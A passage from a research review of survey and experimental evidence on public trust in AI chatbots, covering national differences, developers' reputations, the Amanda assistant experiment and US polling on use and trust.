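|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.67 | −0.33 | −0.23 |
| Perceived trustworthiness of AI | −0.87 | −0.52 | −0.34 |
| Trust in AI | −0.90 | −0.47 | −0.22 |

The unadjusted difference in trust is large for a seven-point scale, but the adjustments remove three-quarters of it. The remaining difference is not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about half a point to a slight rise. The results for acceptance and perceived trustworthiness are more robust.

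Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live under opaque governments object less to opaque AI systems because they are used to unexplained decisions or have learned to defer to authority. They did not measure either tendency. Their results are much the same with democracy scores from 2017, which rules out the alternative that AI had already weakened democracy in the countries that embraced it.

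Income is harder to rule out. Trust in AI was 0.64 points higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones, and taking democracy into account cuts that gap to 0.35. But taking emerging status into account also cuts the trust gap associated with a five-point difference in democracy, from 0.90 to 0.57. Rich countries tend to be democratic, and 47 countries are too few to separate income from democracy with much confidence.

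The adjustment for AI literacy is also debatable, because it relies largely on people's own reports of how much they know about AI and how well they can use it. If people who trust AI are keener to learn about it, the adjustment removes part of a real difference between countries. But it also helps if people in some countries choose higher numbers on any scale, because it removes some of the effect of that habit. Brazilians and South Africans, who live in democracies, gave high marks to everything in the twelve-country study.

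Censorship could produce the same pattern. People in authoritarian countries may read less about AI's failures, or may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Kiss and Rosa-García did not test this. Dropping China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt from the analysis did not weaken the association, but other countries also practise censorship.

Kiss and Rosa-García cite a smaller European survey by Pham and colleagues, which covered 4,004 people in eight countries. People in flawed democracies had a more positive attitude to AI and more trust in government bodies than people in full democracies, which fits stewardship. But they did not have more trust in "AI solutions". General enthusiasm for AI and willingness to rely on it may therefore vary between countries for different reasons.

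The democracy study also leaves out the companies, so it cannot show whether people in authoritarian countries trust AI itself or the organisations behind it.

### Home-grown and foreign companies

Most countries have no leading AI developer of their own, so most people who use a chatbot depend on a foreign company. They may trust it less because it is foreign. Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026) asked people in autumn 2025 how far they trusted global companies based in various countries "to do what is right". In all eight countries shown in its global and Japanese editions, people trusted their own country's companies more than foreign ones, by 7 to 31 percentage points. The Asia-Pacific edition shows the same pattern in five more countries.

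These figures cover companies of every kind, including carmakers and banks. Comparing them with ratings of a particular AI product helps show whether people treat AI similarly. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives ChatGPT's net trust, or trust minus distrust, in 28 countries, based on daily surveys by Morning Consult. The table combines the two sources, with a dash where Laughlin gives no rating.

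| Country | Trust own country's companies | Trust foreign companies | Home advantage | ChatGPT's net trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 75% | 44% | 31 | +3.0 |
| Germany | 63% | 34% | 29 | +21.8 |
| Japan | 58% | 29% | 29 | +21.0 |
| Singapore | 80% | 52% | 28 | – |
| South Korea | 64% | 36% | 28 | +47.1 |
| United Kingdom | 68% | 43% | 25 | +11.2 |
| Malaysia | 77% | 59% | 18 | – |
| China | 90% | 73% | 17 | – |
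| United States | 60% | 44% | 16 | +18.0 |
| India | 89% | 74% | 15 | +72.5 |
| Thailand | 74% | 60% | 14 | +45.7 |
| Mexico | 66% | 55% | 11 | +47.8 |
| Brazil | 60% | 53% | 7 | +55.5 |

ChatGPT is a foreign product everywhere except the United States. In the nine other countries with a rating, it tends to score lower where the home advantage is larger (a correlation of about −0.75). Canadians favour their own companies the most and trust ChatGPT the least.

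This is weak evidence. ChatGPT's score correlates almost as closely, at about 0.7, with trust in foreign companies, and nine countries are too few to tell whether people object to foreign firms in particular or are just harder to please. South Koreans favour their own companies nearly as much as Canadians do, yet they rate ChatGPT highly. Indians trust foreign companies about as much as Canadians trust Canadian ones. ChatGPT is American, but people in 21 other countries trust it more than Americans do. Differences between countries in overall trust are much larger than any advantage a company has at home.

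### Whether people are rating the product or the company

Morning Consult asks survey respondents whether they trust a brand "to do the right thing", almost the same wording that Edelman used for companies. The wording suits a company better than a piece of software, since few people think of software as doing the right thing. A German who says no may mean that ChatGPT makes things up, or that OpenAI will misuse his data.

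Americans gave ChatGPT a net trust score of +18 and OpenAI about +9, but much of this gap may reflect how many people had an opinion of each, rather than greater trust in the system than in its developer. People without an opinion pull a net score towards zero, and 44% of Americans had no opinion of OpenAI. Among those who did have one, OpenAI's net score was about +16. ChatGPT is probably much better known. If 90% of Americans had an opinion of it, its net score among those people would be +20, and the gap would shrink from nine points to about four.

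The developer's nationality cannot be the whole explanation, because trust in two American chatbots, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, has changed differently within the same countries. Between April 2025 and April 2026, ChatGPT's net trust fell by 6.5 points in Australia, while Gemini's rose by 3.2. In Canada, ChatGPT's fell by 3.1 points and Gemini's rose by 0.5. In Vietnam, Gemini gained 31 points and ChatGPT fewer than 6. These differences could come from the chatbots, the companies, or how many people had heard of each.

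Laughlin thinks Google's reputation helped Gemini in Japan, where Google Search is the most trusted brand and Google itself ranks third. Gemini caught up with ChatGPT in trust over the year, but the share of Japanese people using Gemini also rose by nearly 16 points, so they may have come to trust it by using it. ChatGPT is trusted just as much, even though it has no famous parent company.

Ratings of rival products are more informative when they come from the same people, because a person's tendency to rate generously affects both scores. For *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in China between February and April 2025 about ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. They measured two kinds of trust on five-point scales. Cognitive trust is confidence that the product is reliable and can handle complex tasks. Affective trust is closer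 to an emotional bond, and the questions about it covered sharing one's feelings with the chatbot and expecting it to understand and help.

DeepSeek was slightly ahead on cognitive trust (3.58 to 3.50) and further ahead on affective trust (3.44 to 3.18). DeepSeek's lead also depended on how much people trusted the government and its AI policies. The table compares people whose trust in the government and its AI policies was one standard deviation below the average with those one standard deviation above it.

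| Trust in government | Cognitive: DeepSeek | Cognitive: ChatGPT | Affective: DeepSeek | Affective: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.25 |

People who trusted the government more also gave higher ratings to ChatGPT, an American product that the Chinese government is not involved in. Some of the link between trust in government and trust in AI is therefore a general tendency to trust, or to give high ratings. But the increase was larger for DeepSeek, at 0.45 points against 0.24 for ChatGPT on cognitive trust and 0.48 against 0.14 on affective trust. This difference is what one would expect from stewardship, and it is better evidence for stewardship than any comparison of national averages.

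This result has other possible explanations, though. Respondents who thought it wise to praise the Party may also have thought it wise to praise a Chinese chatbot. The survey began only weeks after DeepSeek had become a source of national pride, which probably affected government supporters most. DeepSeek's overall lead may be partly because people in China have to get around official restrictions to use ChatGPT, which probably lowered ChatGPT's score for running smoothly. The sample was also unusual because everyone in it had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products, and many were students.

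Huang and colleagues asked about the chatbots, not the companies, but they introduced each chatbot by naming its developer, and DeepSeek shares its name with the company that makes it. The two chatbots also differ in many ways besides nationality. A Chinese user may feel closer to DeepSeek because it is Chinese, or because it writes better Chinese.

An American experiment removed that difficulty by keeping the system the same. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, told 403 adults about a new chatbot. Half read that it was called DiscoveryAI and came from an American company, and the rest that it was called ZhengheAI and came from a Chinese company. Everyone then talked to the same OpenAI model.

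A chatbot's nationality seems to affect whether people think it means well more than whether they think it works. Before the conversation, participants who thought the chatbot was Chinese trusted its benevolence and integrity less than those who thought it was American. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which means that a random person from the "American" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the "Chinese" group about 57% of the time. Trust in the chatbot's ability was nearly the same in both groups. In China, too, the home product had a larger lead on emotional trust than on competence.

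The chatbot then argued against each participant's view, either on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Participants moved towards its position by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the "American" and "Chinese" versions. Despite their initial suspicion, participants did not rate the "Chinese" version as significantly more biased afterwards.

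But listening to an argument about social media carries little risk, so the experiment shows less about willingness to be vulnerable. Liu and colleagues did not ask about benevolence and integrity again after the conversation, and both companies were fictional, so neither had a history of scandals. Someone deciding whether to upload her medical records to ZhengheAI would have more to lose, and might care much more about who owned it.

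## Does a company's reputation change trust in its AI system?

A bad reputation can make people distrust a company's AI system, especially if they believe the company controls how the system behaves. The most detailed evidence comes from *Conversational AI Agents*, Saffarizadeh's 2020 doctoral dissertation at Georgia State University. In one experiment, randomly chosen participants read that a company had harmed its customers, while the others read a reassuring description. Everyone then judged the company's digital assistant, which none had used.

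### How distrust spreads from a company to its product

Suppose the woman with the sore back reads that the company that built her pharmacy's chatbot secretly sold health data. The chatbot's answers are as good as before, but she may now hesitate to rely on them.

A developer's reputation can change a user's trust in its chatbot only if she sees the two as belonging together. Psychologists use the term entitativity for the degree to which separate things look like a single unit. She then uses what she knows about the developer to guess what the chatbot is for. Companies build products to serve their own ends, so if she thinks the developer wants to exploit her, she has reason to expect its chatbot to exploit her too. How strongly she expects this depends on how much control she thinks the developer has.

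Saffarizadeh describes several ways a developer can control an AI system. The developer chooses the data and training goals that shape the system's behaviour. It can restrict what the system does, for instance by making a voice assistant shop only at the developer's own store. It also often runs the system on its own servers, which makes the developer and the system seem closer.

According to balance theory in social psychology, people also like their opinions of connected things to agree. Someone who distrusts a company but likes its chatbot can resolve the conflict by coming to dislike the chatbot, or by deciding that it has little to do with the company. Separating the two is easier if she has trained the chatbot herself and thinks of it as hers.

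Saffarizadeh compares an AI system to a child, whose behaviour might come from its parents, its upbringing or its own choices. The comparison suggests three features that should affect how much distrust carries over:

- Embedding: the company can build its own values into the system, which should increase the carry-over.
- Retraining: users can teach the system to behave as they like, which should reduce it.
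- Autonomy: the system sets its own objectives, which should also reduce it, because the company's aims no longer explain what the system does.

The dissertation's own names for these features are inheritability, trainability and freewill.

### An assistant called Amanda

Saffarizadeh recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, and analysed the answers of the 489 who passed the attention checks. Participants read about NextGen, an invented company that makes digital assistants. A computer-generated voice also read the text aloud in the style of a newsreader to strengthen its effect.

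After rating NextGen, participants read about its assistant, Amanda. They learned whether NextGen could embed its values in Amanda, whether users could retrain it, and whether it could make choices based on its own objectives. Two descriptions of the company and two versions of each feature gave 16 combinations, and between 24 and 37 people read each one. Participants then rated eight statements about Amanda, for example that it would "exploit users' vulnerability given the chance". The table shows their average distrust on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column shows the difference NextGen's reputation made, calculated before rounding.

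| NextGen can embed its values | Users can retrain Amanda | Amanda sets its own objectives | Distrust, good reputation | Distrust, bad reputation | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 1.92 | 3.76 | 1.83 |
| No | No | Yes | 3.25 | 4.21 | 0.97 |
| No | Yes | No | 2.60 | 3.03 | 0.43 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3.22 | 3.38 | 0.16 |
| Yes | No | No | 2.40 | 5.47 | 3.07 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3.60 | 5.41 | 1.81 |
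| Yes | Yes | No | 2.46 | 3.74 | 1.28 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.94 | 5.03 | 2.09 |

A bad reputation for NextGen raised distrust in Amanda by 1.83 points when Amanda had none of the three features, and by 3.07 points when NextGen could embed its values. When NextGen could not embed its values but users could retrain Amanda, distrust rose by only 0.43 points, which is small enough to be chance in groups of this size.

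Retraining made people distrust the bad company's assistant less (3.03 instead of 3.76) and the good company's assistant more (2.60 instead of 1.92). Each change accounted for about half of the narrowing in the gap between them. Perhaps some people worried about what other users would teach Amanda.

The descriptions changed opinions of NextGen by 3.5 points, from 2.76 to 6.28 on a similar scale. Distrust in Amanda rose by about 1.5 points on average, roughly two-fifths as much as opinions of NextGen changed. This proportion was 87% when the only feature was that NextGen could embed its values in Amanda, and 5% when users could retrain an autonomous Amanda and NextGen could not embed its values. In the invented towns described earlier, the chatbot in town C lost as much trust as its developer, while the chatbot in town A lost none. The results for NextGen could be close to those in either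 town, depending on how much control people thought the company had.

The average effect means that if we randomly paired someone who read about the bad company with someone who read about the good one, the first would distrust Amanda more about three times in four.

### What each feature does

Saffarizadeh used a regression to estimate the effects of the features across all 16 groups at once. It also took account of age, gender, education, experience with digital assistants and a general tendency to distrust people. Leaving those aside, the result was:

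Distrust in Amanda = constant + 1.47B + 0.08E − 0.01R + 0.91A + 1.24(B × E) − 0.95(B × R) − 0.44(B × A)

When Amanda has no embedding, retraining or autonomy, a bad reputation for NextGen raises distrust by 1.47 points compared with a good one. Embedding increases this effect by 1.24 points, while retraining reduces it by 0.95 and autonomy by 0.44. The effect is therefore 2.71 points with embedding alone and 0.52 with retraining alone.

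The evidence that embedding strengthens the carry-over is strong because the estimate of 1.24 is more than four times its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). The evidence that retraining weakens the carry-over is nearly as strong. The evidence that autonomy reduces it is much weaker. That result passes the usual threshold for statistical significance only because Saffarizadeh used a one-tailed test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction. A standard two-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.10, and the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of 0.96 points to an increase of 0.08. One passage in the dissertation describes autonomy as strengthening the carry-over, but this must be a mistake, since the published estimate is negative.

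The regression also assumes that each feature has the same effect on the carry-over whatever other features Amanda has, which looks wrong for autonomy. When users could not retrain Amanda, autonomy cut the average rise from 2.45 points to 1.39, but when they could, the rise went from 0.85 to 1.13. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance would seldom produce such a large difference between the two effects (p is about 0.01), although this is only one of several patterns that one could look for in the table. The pattern may reflect confusion among participants who read both descriptions, because it is hard to imagine an assistant that users can "completely retrain" and that also makes "completely autonomous choices".

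When the company had a good reputation, embedding and retraining made almost no difference to distrust overall (0.08 and −0.01 points). This contradicted Saffarizadeh's prediction that embedding would make people warier even of a company they did not distrust, because the company could use that power against them later. People minded a company building its values into Amanda only when they had been given a reason to dislike those values.

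Autonomy made people more distrustful, by 0.91 points when NextGen had a good reputation and 0.47 points when it had a bad one. Autonomy may therefore weaken the link between a company's reputation and trust in its product, but only because a company with a good reputation loses more trust.

Saffarizadeh suggests that developers protect their assistants from bad publicity by designing or presenting them as free of the developer's values, retrainable and autonomous. The first two suggestions fit the results, but autonomy would probably make matters worse. Saffarizadeh partly acknowledges this in the dissertation by proposing to offset the harm with human-like features such as a name and a voice.

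It is also worrying that a single sentence about whether NextGen could embed its values in Amanda, which participants could not check, was enough to change their answers. A company that deserved its bad reputation might use a similar sentence, true or not, to shield its products from that reputation.

### From distrust to trust

A person can have little distrust of an assistant without trusting it. Saffarizadeh defines distrust as a confident expectation of bad conduct, and points out that one person can trust and distrust the same assistant in different matters. Someone might not expect the assistant Amanda to harm them, but still not think it good enough to manage their diary.

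*Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping, 2024) reports four randomised experiments on how trust in a developer carries over to its AI system. Trust carried over more strongly when the developer could steer the system, and less strongly when users could steer it or when it was autonomous. This matches the pattern for distrust, and the experiments give stronger evidence for the effect of autonomy than the dissertation did.

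The article's terms differ slightly from the dissertation's. The article replaces "inheritability" with "creator-based steerability", which is not quite the same, because a developer could train its values into a model and then lose the ability to direct it. It also replaces "trainability" with "user-based steerability" and "freewill" with "autonomy". "Autonomy" is the better term, since "freewill" brings to mind robots in films.

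Four experiments provide stronger evidence than one, but these do not provide independent confirmation. Keil supervised the dissertation and Maruping sat on its examining committee, so the same small group of researchers produced both sets of results.

Saffarizadeh and colleagues connect their findings to alignment by asking whose goals a system should follow. A system that follows its developer's goals will reassure people who trust the developer and alarm those who do not. They therefore advise developers to move away from a single set of goals and values for everyone. This may win trust that the system does not always deserve. For example, a chatbot that adopted the values of a user who wanted to stop taking his heart medication might please him but seriously harm him.

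### The same chatbot under two names

The people who judged Amanda never spoke to it, while participants in the experiment by Liu and colleagues talked to the same chatbot under an American or a Chinese label. The Chinese label lowered trust in the chatbot's good intentions by about a quarter of a standard deviation, whereas NextGen's bad reputation raised distrust in Amanda by about one standard deviation. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but a company's record of harming customers seems to reduce trust much more than a foreign label does.

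The label made no significant difference to anything else. This could mean that there was no effect or that the study was too small to detect one, so Liu and colleagues used two methods to find out which. Equivalence tests check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen size, here 0.28 standard deviations. Bayes factors compare how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference".

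| Outcome | Do the data rule out a difference above 0.28 standard deviations? | How many times better "no difference" fits the data |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | Yes | 20 |
| Change of opinion after the conversation | Yes | 12 |
| Perceived objectivity | Narrowly not | 9 |

So there is fairly strong evidence that the label did not affect trust in the chatbot's ability or how persuasive the chatbot was. The evidence is weaker for the political topic, government surveillance, when taken on its own, because "no difference" fitted those data only 3.5 times better than a difference did. That is unfortunate, since Americans seem most likely to be suspicious of a Chinese company on this topic.

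People might also resist a chatbot without admitting it in a questionnaire, so Liu and colleagues analysed the 1,209 messages that participants wrote during the conversations. The label did not detectably affect the positions people took, how often they conceded a point or argued back, or how emotional they were. Inattention cannot explain the result either, because the researchers excluded anyone who could not recall the chatbot's name and country of origin.

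One reason people accept arguments from a chatbot whose motives they doubt may be that they can judge the arguments for themselves. For example, a person can consider whether social media makes people stupid without trusting whoever raises the question, but most people would have to trust the source of a claim about how two medicines interact. If this is right, a developer's reputation should matter most when people rely on the system for claims they can't check, or let it act for them.

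The Amanda experiment gives this idea some support. Saffarizadeh asked how likely participants were to hand Amanda various tasks. Distrust in Amanda explained 24% of the variation in their willingness to delegate critical tasks, which were monitoring their health, watching their security cameras and scheduling an important business meeting. It explained only 5% for noncritical tasks, which were buying groceries, choosing a birthday present for an acquaintance and finding people to date. (Some would say that a bad date is more dangerous than a badly scheduled meeting.)

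This part of the study shows only a correlation. Cautious people may both distrust assistants and keep important jobs to themselves, without the first causing the second. Participants also only predicted what they would do, whereas the conversations with the "Chinese" chatbot showed how people actually responded.

### When the AI contradicts its owner

Reputations also depend on what organisations promise. In *When Talk and Walk Diverge*, Ghasemaghaei (2026) used a hiring scenario to study how 349 employees would react if an AI system's recommendation contradicted the organisation's stated hiring policy.

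A contradiction made participants feel more strongly that the organisation had broken an unwritten promise. Participants who felt this more strongly tended to trust the AI's integrity less and rely less on its recommendation. The backlash also depended on whether the policy stressed performance or diversity, and it was stronger when the message was value-laden.

The organisation here deployed the system and may have had no part in building it. A pharmacy could be in the same position if it promised always to suggest the cheapest suitable medicine, and its chatbot then recommended an expensive brand. Customers might lose trust in the chatbot because of a pharmacy promise that the chatbot's developer knew nothing about.

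The result suggests that a company's good name can also hurt trust in its AI, because admirable principles give people a standard to hold the AI to. Ghasemaghaei also found that a broken promise provoked a stronger reaction among people who thought AI was less opaque, possibly because they were less willing to blame the recommendation on a quirk of the software.

### How far this applies to real companies

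NextGen was an extreme case. Saffarizadeh refined the descriptions in four pilot studies with 512 people, and participants who read the unfavorable one rated their distrust of the company at 6.28 out of 7 on average. Few real developers can be so distrusted by almost everyone. In the twelve-country survey, Americans were only mildly distrustful of AI developers. If the carry-over is proportional, a scandal that raised distrust of a company by one point would raise distrust of its assistant by about 0.4 points, so most scandals would have a modest effect.

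The experiment also had no group that read a neutral description. It shows that a bad reputation leads to more distrust than a good one, but not whether a good reputation reduces distrust, a bad one increases it, or both. A company deciding whether to spend money on its image would need to know which.

The design may have exaggerated the carry-over in other ways. Participants rated NextGen on eight statements, then rated Amanda a few minutes later on eight nearly identical ones. Anyone who wanted to seem consistent would have given similar answers. Participants who had just read that the company hurts its customers and can put its own values into its assistant could also easily guess what the researcher expected them to say about the assistant. This second problem is worst for embedding, the feature with the largest effect.

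Participants also knew nothing else about NextGen or Amanda. Real users have their own experience with a chatbot, habits that are hard to break and friends who recommend it, all of which could outweigh a news story. On the other hand, people whose own medical records had leaked might react far more strongly than participants who were paid a dollar to read about an imaginary leak.

Nearly all the statements about Amanda concerned deceit, manipulation and harm, so they measured what people thought of its intentions and included little about its ability. The experiment therefore cannot show that a bad reputation lowers a system's perceived ability, and the national labels had no effect on perceived ability. A company's name may affect perceived benevolence and integrity but not perceived ability. This would fit the survey finding that people everywhere trust AI's technical ability more than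 its safety.

Both experiments used American participants, and the people who judged Amanda did so before ChatGPT existed. Most of them used digital assistants at least once a week, but in 2020 that meant asking Siri or Alexa to set a timer or play a song. People who now discuss their marriages with a chatbot may see it as much more separate from the company that made it.

### Models that anyone can download

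Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, known as weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. In a similar case, where an open-source model runs entirely on the user's device and never contacts its maker's servers, Saffarizadeh expects users to see little connection between the model's intentions and the maker's.

The experiment did not include such a model, but the table gives some idea of what to expect. If people believe that a developer's influence ends when it publishes a model, the closest match is the assistant that users can retrain and that does not carry the company's values. A bad reputation raised distrust of that assistant by 0.43 points. If people realise that the developer has already shaped the model in training, the better match is the assistant that carries the company's values but that users can retrain, where the rise was 1.28 points.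 Both figures are far below the 3.07 points for an assistant that only the company could shape.

Few people will retrain a model, though. Most will come across an open-weight model inside somebody else's product, perhaps without knowing it. The pharmacy might download a model, adjust it and put its own name on the chatbot. Its customers would have no more control than before, and they might judge the chatbot by the pharmacy's reputation instead of the developer's.

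People who worry less about a distrusted company's model because they can download it may be partly right. If the model runs on their own computer with no outside connection, the company cannot read their conversations or change the model. But the model keeps any bias or fault the company trained into it. Retraining can remove some of these faults, but it can also remove useful safeguards.

### Agents that act on their own

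AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, such as planning a trip and booking the flights. If people see agents as autonomous, the Amanda results suggest that people will distrust them more than simpler assistants, and that a company's good reputation will do less to reduce that distrust. In those results, the gap in distrust between the good and the bad company's assistant was, on average, 1.65 points without autonomy and 1.26 points with it.

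Amanda's autonomy was unusual, however, because the autonomous version chose its own objectives. A person who asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon has already chosen the objective and left only the steps to the agent. People might be much less suspicious of an agent that only picks an airline. Even participants who read that Amanda was completely autonomous were not convinced, and rated its freedom to choose at 4.27 out of 7.

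People might see more freedom in an AI system than it has. Saffarizadeh cites psychological research in which people thought animated characters had free will when they moved at random, but not when they followed a fixed sequence. Chatbots often give different answers to the same question because their software includes an element of chance, and some users may take this as a sign that a chatbot has a mind of its own.

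If users stop associating an agent with its developer, they may also stop holding the developer responsible for what the agent does. Ryan has a similar worry that talk of trustworthy AI lets companies escape blame. If an agent spent a customer's savings on the wrong flights, a company would still have trained it, tested it and decided to sell it.

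## Does the system's own performance change trust?

Americans who use AI often are far more likely than others to trust its answers, but they worry about privacy and jobs almost as much as people who never use it. A system that works well may improve people's opinion of its ability without changing their view of its purpose. But most of the evidence is correlational, and polls give conflicting results on whether trust is rising as more people use AI.

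### What people can learn by using AI

Suppose the woman with the sore back has asked her pharmacy's chatbot twenty questions, and every answer has matched the leaflet in the box. She has good reason to trust the chatbot's ability, at least on questions a leaflet can answer. She has learned little about benevolence or integrity, because a pharmacy that sold her questions to an insurer could still give her correct answers.

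If a user catches a chatbot's mistake, she will probably think less of its ability. Some mistakes also look like bad faith, such as inventing a medical study to support its advice. But she can learn only from mistakes she notices, so she may come to trust a chatbot that is often wrong about things she can't check. News that AI can do something new, such as read X-rays, gives her second-hand evidence of ability. It may also make her wonder what the company plans to do with that ability, which is a question about its benevolence.

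The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 Americans. Heavy users are those who had used AI "many times" or almost every day in the past month. The table shows the effects people expected AI to have over the next ten years.

| Expected effect of AI | Heavy users | Light users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for medical research | 72% | 52% | 31% |
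| Good for education and skills | 44% | 23% | 14% |
| Bad for jobs | 57% | 59% | 58% |
| Bad for children's safety online | 55% | 63% | 66% |
| Bad for privacy and data security | 69% | 69% | 68% |

Heavy users were much more hopeful than non-users about what AI could help people do, but about as worried about jobs and privacy. Non-users were more often unsure, which hides a small difference. Among people with an opinion, 78% of non-users and 73% of heavy users expected harm to privacy. Using AI may not have caused these differences, because people who expect good things from AI are more likely to try it.

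### What students trust in ChatGPT

Experience may also make a product's reputation less important. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, most of whom used ChatGPT more than once a week. The students rated ChatGPT on seven qualities and said how much they trusted it overall.

| Quality | Correlation with trust | Effect with the other six held constant |
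|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Transparency | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Ease of use | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Low ethical risk | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Predictability | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Reputation | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Human-likeness | 0.14 | −0.01 |

Only expertise and low ethical risk had statistically significant effects of their own. Ethical risk is closer to integrity than to ability, so these students did not judge ChatGPT on ability alone. Bouyzourn and Birch list predictability among the qualities that matter most, but it ranks fifth in their own figures.

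The result for reputation seems to contradict the Amanda experiment, perhaps because participants in that experiment had never used the assistant and had little besides reputation to go on. The students also all rated the same well-known product, so their views of its reputation could not differ as much as views of a good and a bad NextGen. In addition, they rated ChatGPT's reputation rather than OpenAI's, and a student could think ChatGPT well regarded but OpenAI untrustworthy.

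The study had only 115 participants, two-thirds of whom studied computer science. With a sample that small, the true correlation for reputation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.40, so the study doesn't clearly show whether reputation matters less than predictability. Students who already trusted ChatGPT may also have rated its expertise generously.

Frequent users trusted ChatGPT more than infrequent ones (3.43 against 2.85 on a five-point scale). Interviews with four students suggest that errors lead people to trust it with fewer tasks, but not to stop trusting it altogether. One computer science postgraduate stopped trusting ChatGPT with complex questions after he looked up its references and found that they did not exist, but he still trusted it to check his grammar. An undergraduate trusted it to find faults in his code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug".

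Finding references was the least trusted of the eleven tasks in the survey, yet trust in ChatGPT's references was the best predictor of overall trust. Bouyzourn and Birch see this as a sign that students rely too much on fluent answers. A simpler explanation is that most students had heard that ChatGPT invented references, so only the most trusting said they trusted its references.

### News of new abilities

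People often hear about an AI system before they try it. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) tested how 1,491 American adults reacted to news about AI in spring 2024. A random half read three short texts about advances in AI, and the others read about non-AI scientific advances on similar subjects. After each text, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided".

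| Subject | AI text | Science text | Trust in AI lower by (standard deviations) | Chance that a random reader of the science text trusted it more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 | 72% |
| Medicine | Software that detects cervical cancer in images | An experimental treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 | 56% |
| Dating | Chatbots as romantic partners | The brain chemistry of love | 1.22 | 87% |

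The last column is a rough calculation from the published results and assumes that answers are bell-shaped.

Nikolova and Angrisani found that people trusted the AI advances in their experiment less than the scientific ones. This does not show that news about AI lowers trust in it, because every participant read something and the experiment did not measure trust beforehand. The AI texts could even have raised trust in AI.

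Some of the pairs are also hard to compare. Trusting a chatbot as a romantic partner could end in heartbreak, while believing a fact about brain chemistry carries almost no risk. The medical pair is the fairest comparison, since both texts describe ways to fight cancer, and it produced the smallest gap. But the researchers accidentally left out the source of the science text, which may have reduced trust in it and made AI look better by comparison.

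The medical gap was 0.35 standard deviations among women and 0.03 among men. Both texts concerned cancers of the female reproductive organs, so women had more to lose if the technology failed. This can't fully explain the difference, because the gap was also wider among women for language and dating.

Nikolova and Angrisani also asked participants how excited or afraid they felt, whether they understood the advance, and whether it could benefit humanity. In medicine, these answers statistically accounted for 90% of the gap in trust, mainly because participants found the AI less exciting. In dating, doubts about the benefit mattered most. Participants may have believed the chatbots could hold a conversation but not seen whom they would help. News of an impressive ability will not raise trust much if its purpose seems bad. However, the direction of cause and effect is uncertain, because distrust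 of an invention may lead people to doubt its benefits.

### Warmer, but no more competent

People do not automatically think AI is more competent when systems improve. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a new sample of about 1,000 Americans each month to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They collected nearly 12,000 usable metaphors in twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024.

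They then used language models to score the answers. They measured human-likeness by having a model estimate whether "he" or "she" fitted a sentence such as "AI is a teacher" better than "it". They measured warmth and competence by using software to compare each metaphor's meaning with lists of words such as those for kind or capable people. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. People compared AI more often to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine.

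Developers released much stronger models during these months, so perceived competence did not follow actual ability. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or more people ran into mistakes. The scoring could also be responsible, since "search engine" sounds more competent than "friend" whatever the speaker thinks of AI. The software also made mistakes, such as classing "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm. Warmth scores range from −1 to 1, so a large percentage rise may be a small absolute change.

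Warmth and competence each predicted trust about as strongly as how often people used AI did. A friendlier chatbot might therefore gain trust without giving better answers. But the study's main results do not include how trust changed over time, so they cannot show that this happened.

### Is trust rising with use?

American pollsters have tracked use and trust more directly. The table compares Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from the research organisation NORC, and a survey by AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre NORC runs with the Associated Press.

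| Survey | Use | Trust in information from AI | Wider views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 to March 2026 | Have used AI for research: 37% → 51% | Can trust it most or almost all of the time: 22% → 21% | AI's leaders do not represent my interests: 37% → 47% |
| AP-NORC, summer 2024 to summer 2026 | Use chatbots daily: 6% → 11% | Not confident that it is reliable: 64% → 49% | AI will hurt society: 44% → 52% (from September 2025) |
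| NORC, April to November 2025 | Use AI daily in personal life: about 15% → 21% | Some or a lot of trust: 50% (asked only in November) | AI will make society worse: 51% → 54% (from August) |

Only the Quinnipiac poll shows use rising while trust stays flat. In the AP-NORC survey, confidence in AI's information clearly improved, possibly before Quinnipiac first asked in April 2025. The two polls also offer different answer options. Most of the change in the AP-NORC survey was a rise in people who were "somewhat confident", from 30% to 41%, and such people might tell Quinnipiac that they trust AI "only some of the time" both before and after the change. However, the share who told Quinnipiac that they could hardly ever trust AI rose from 24% to 27%, which does not fit this explanation.

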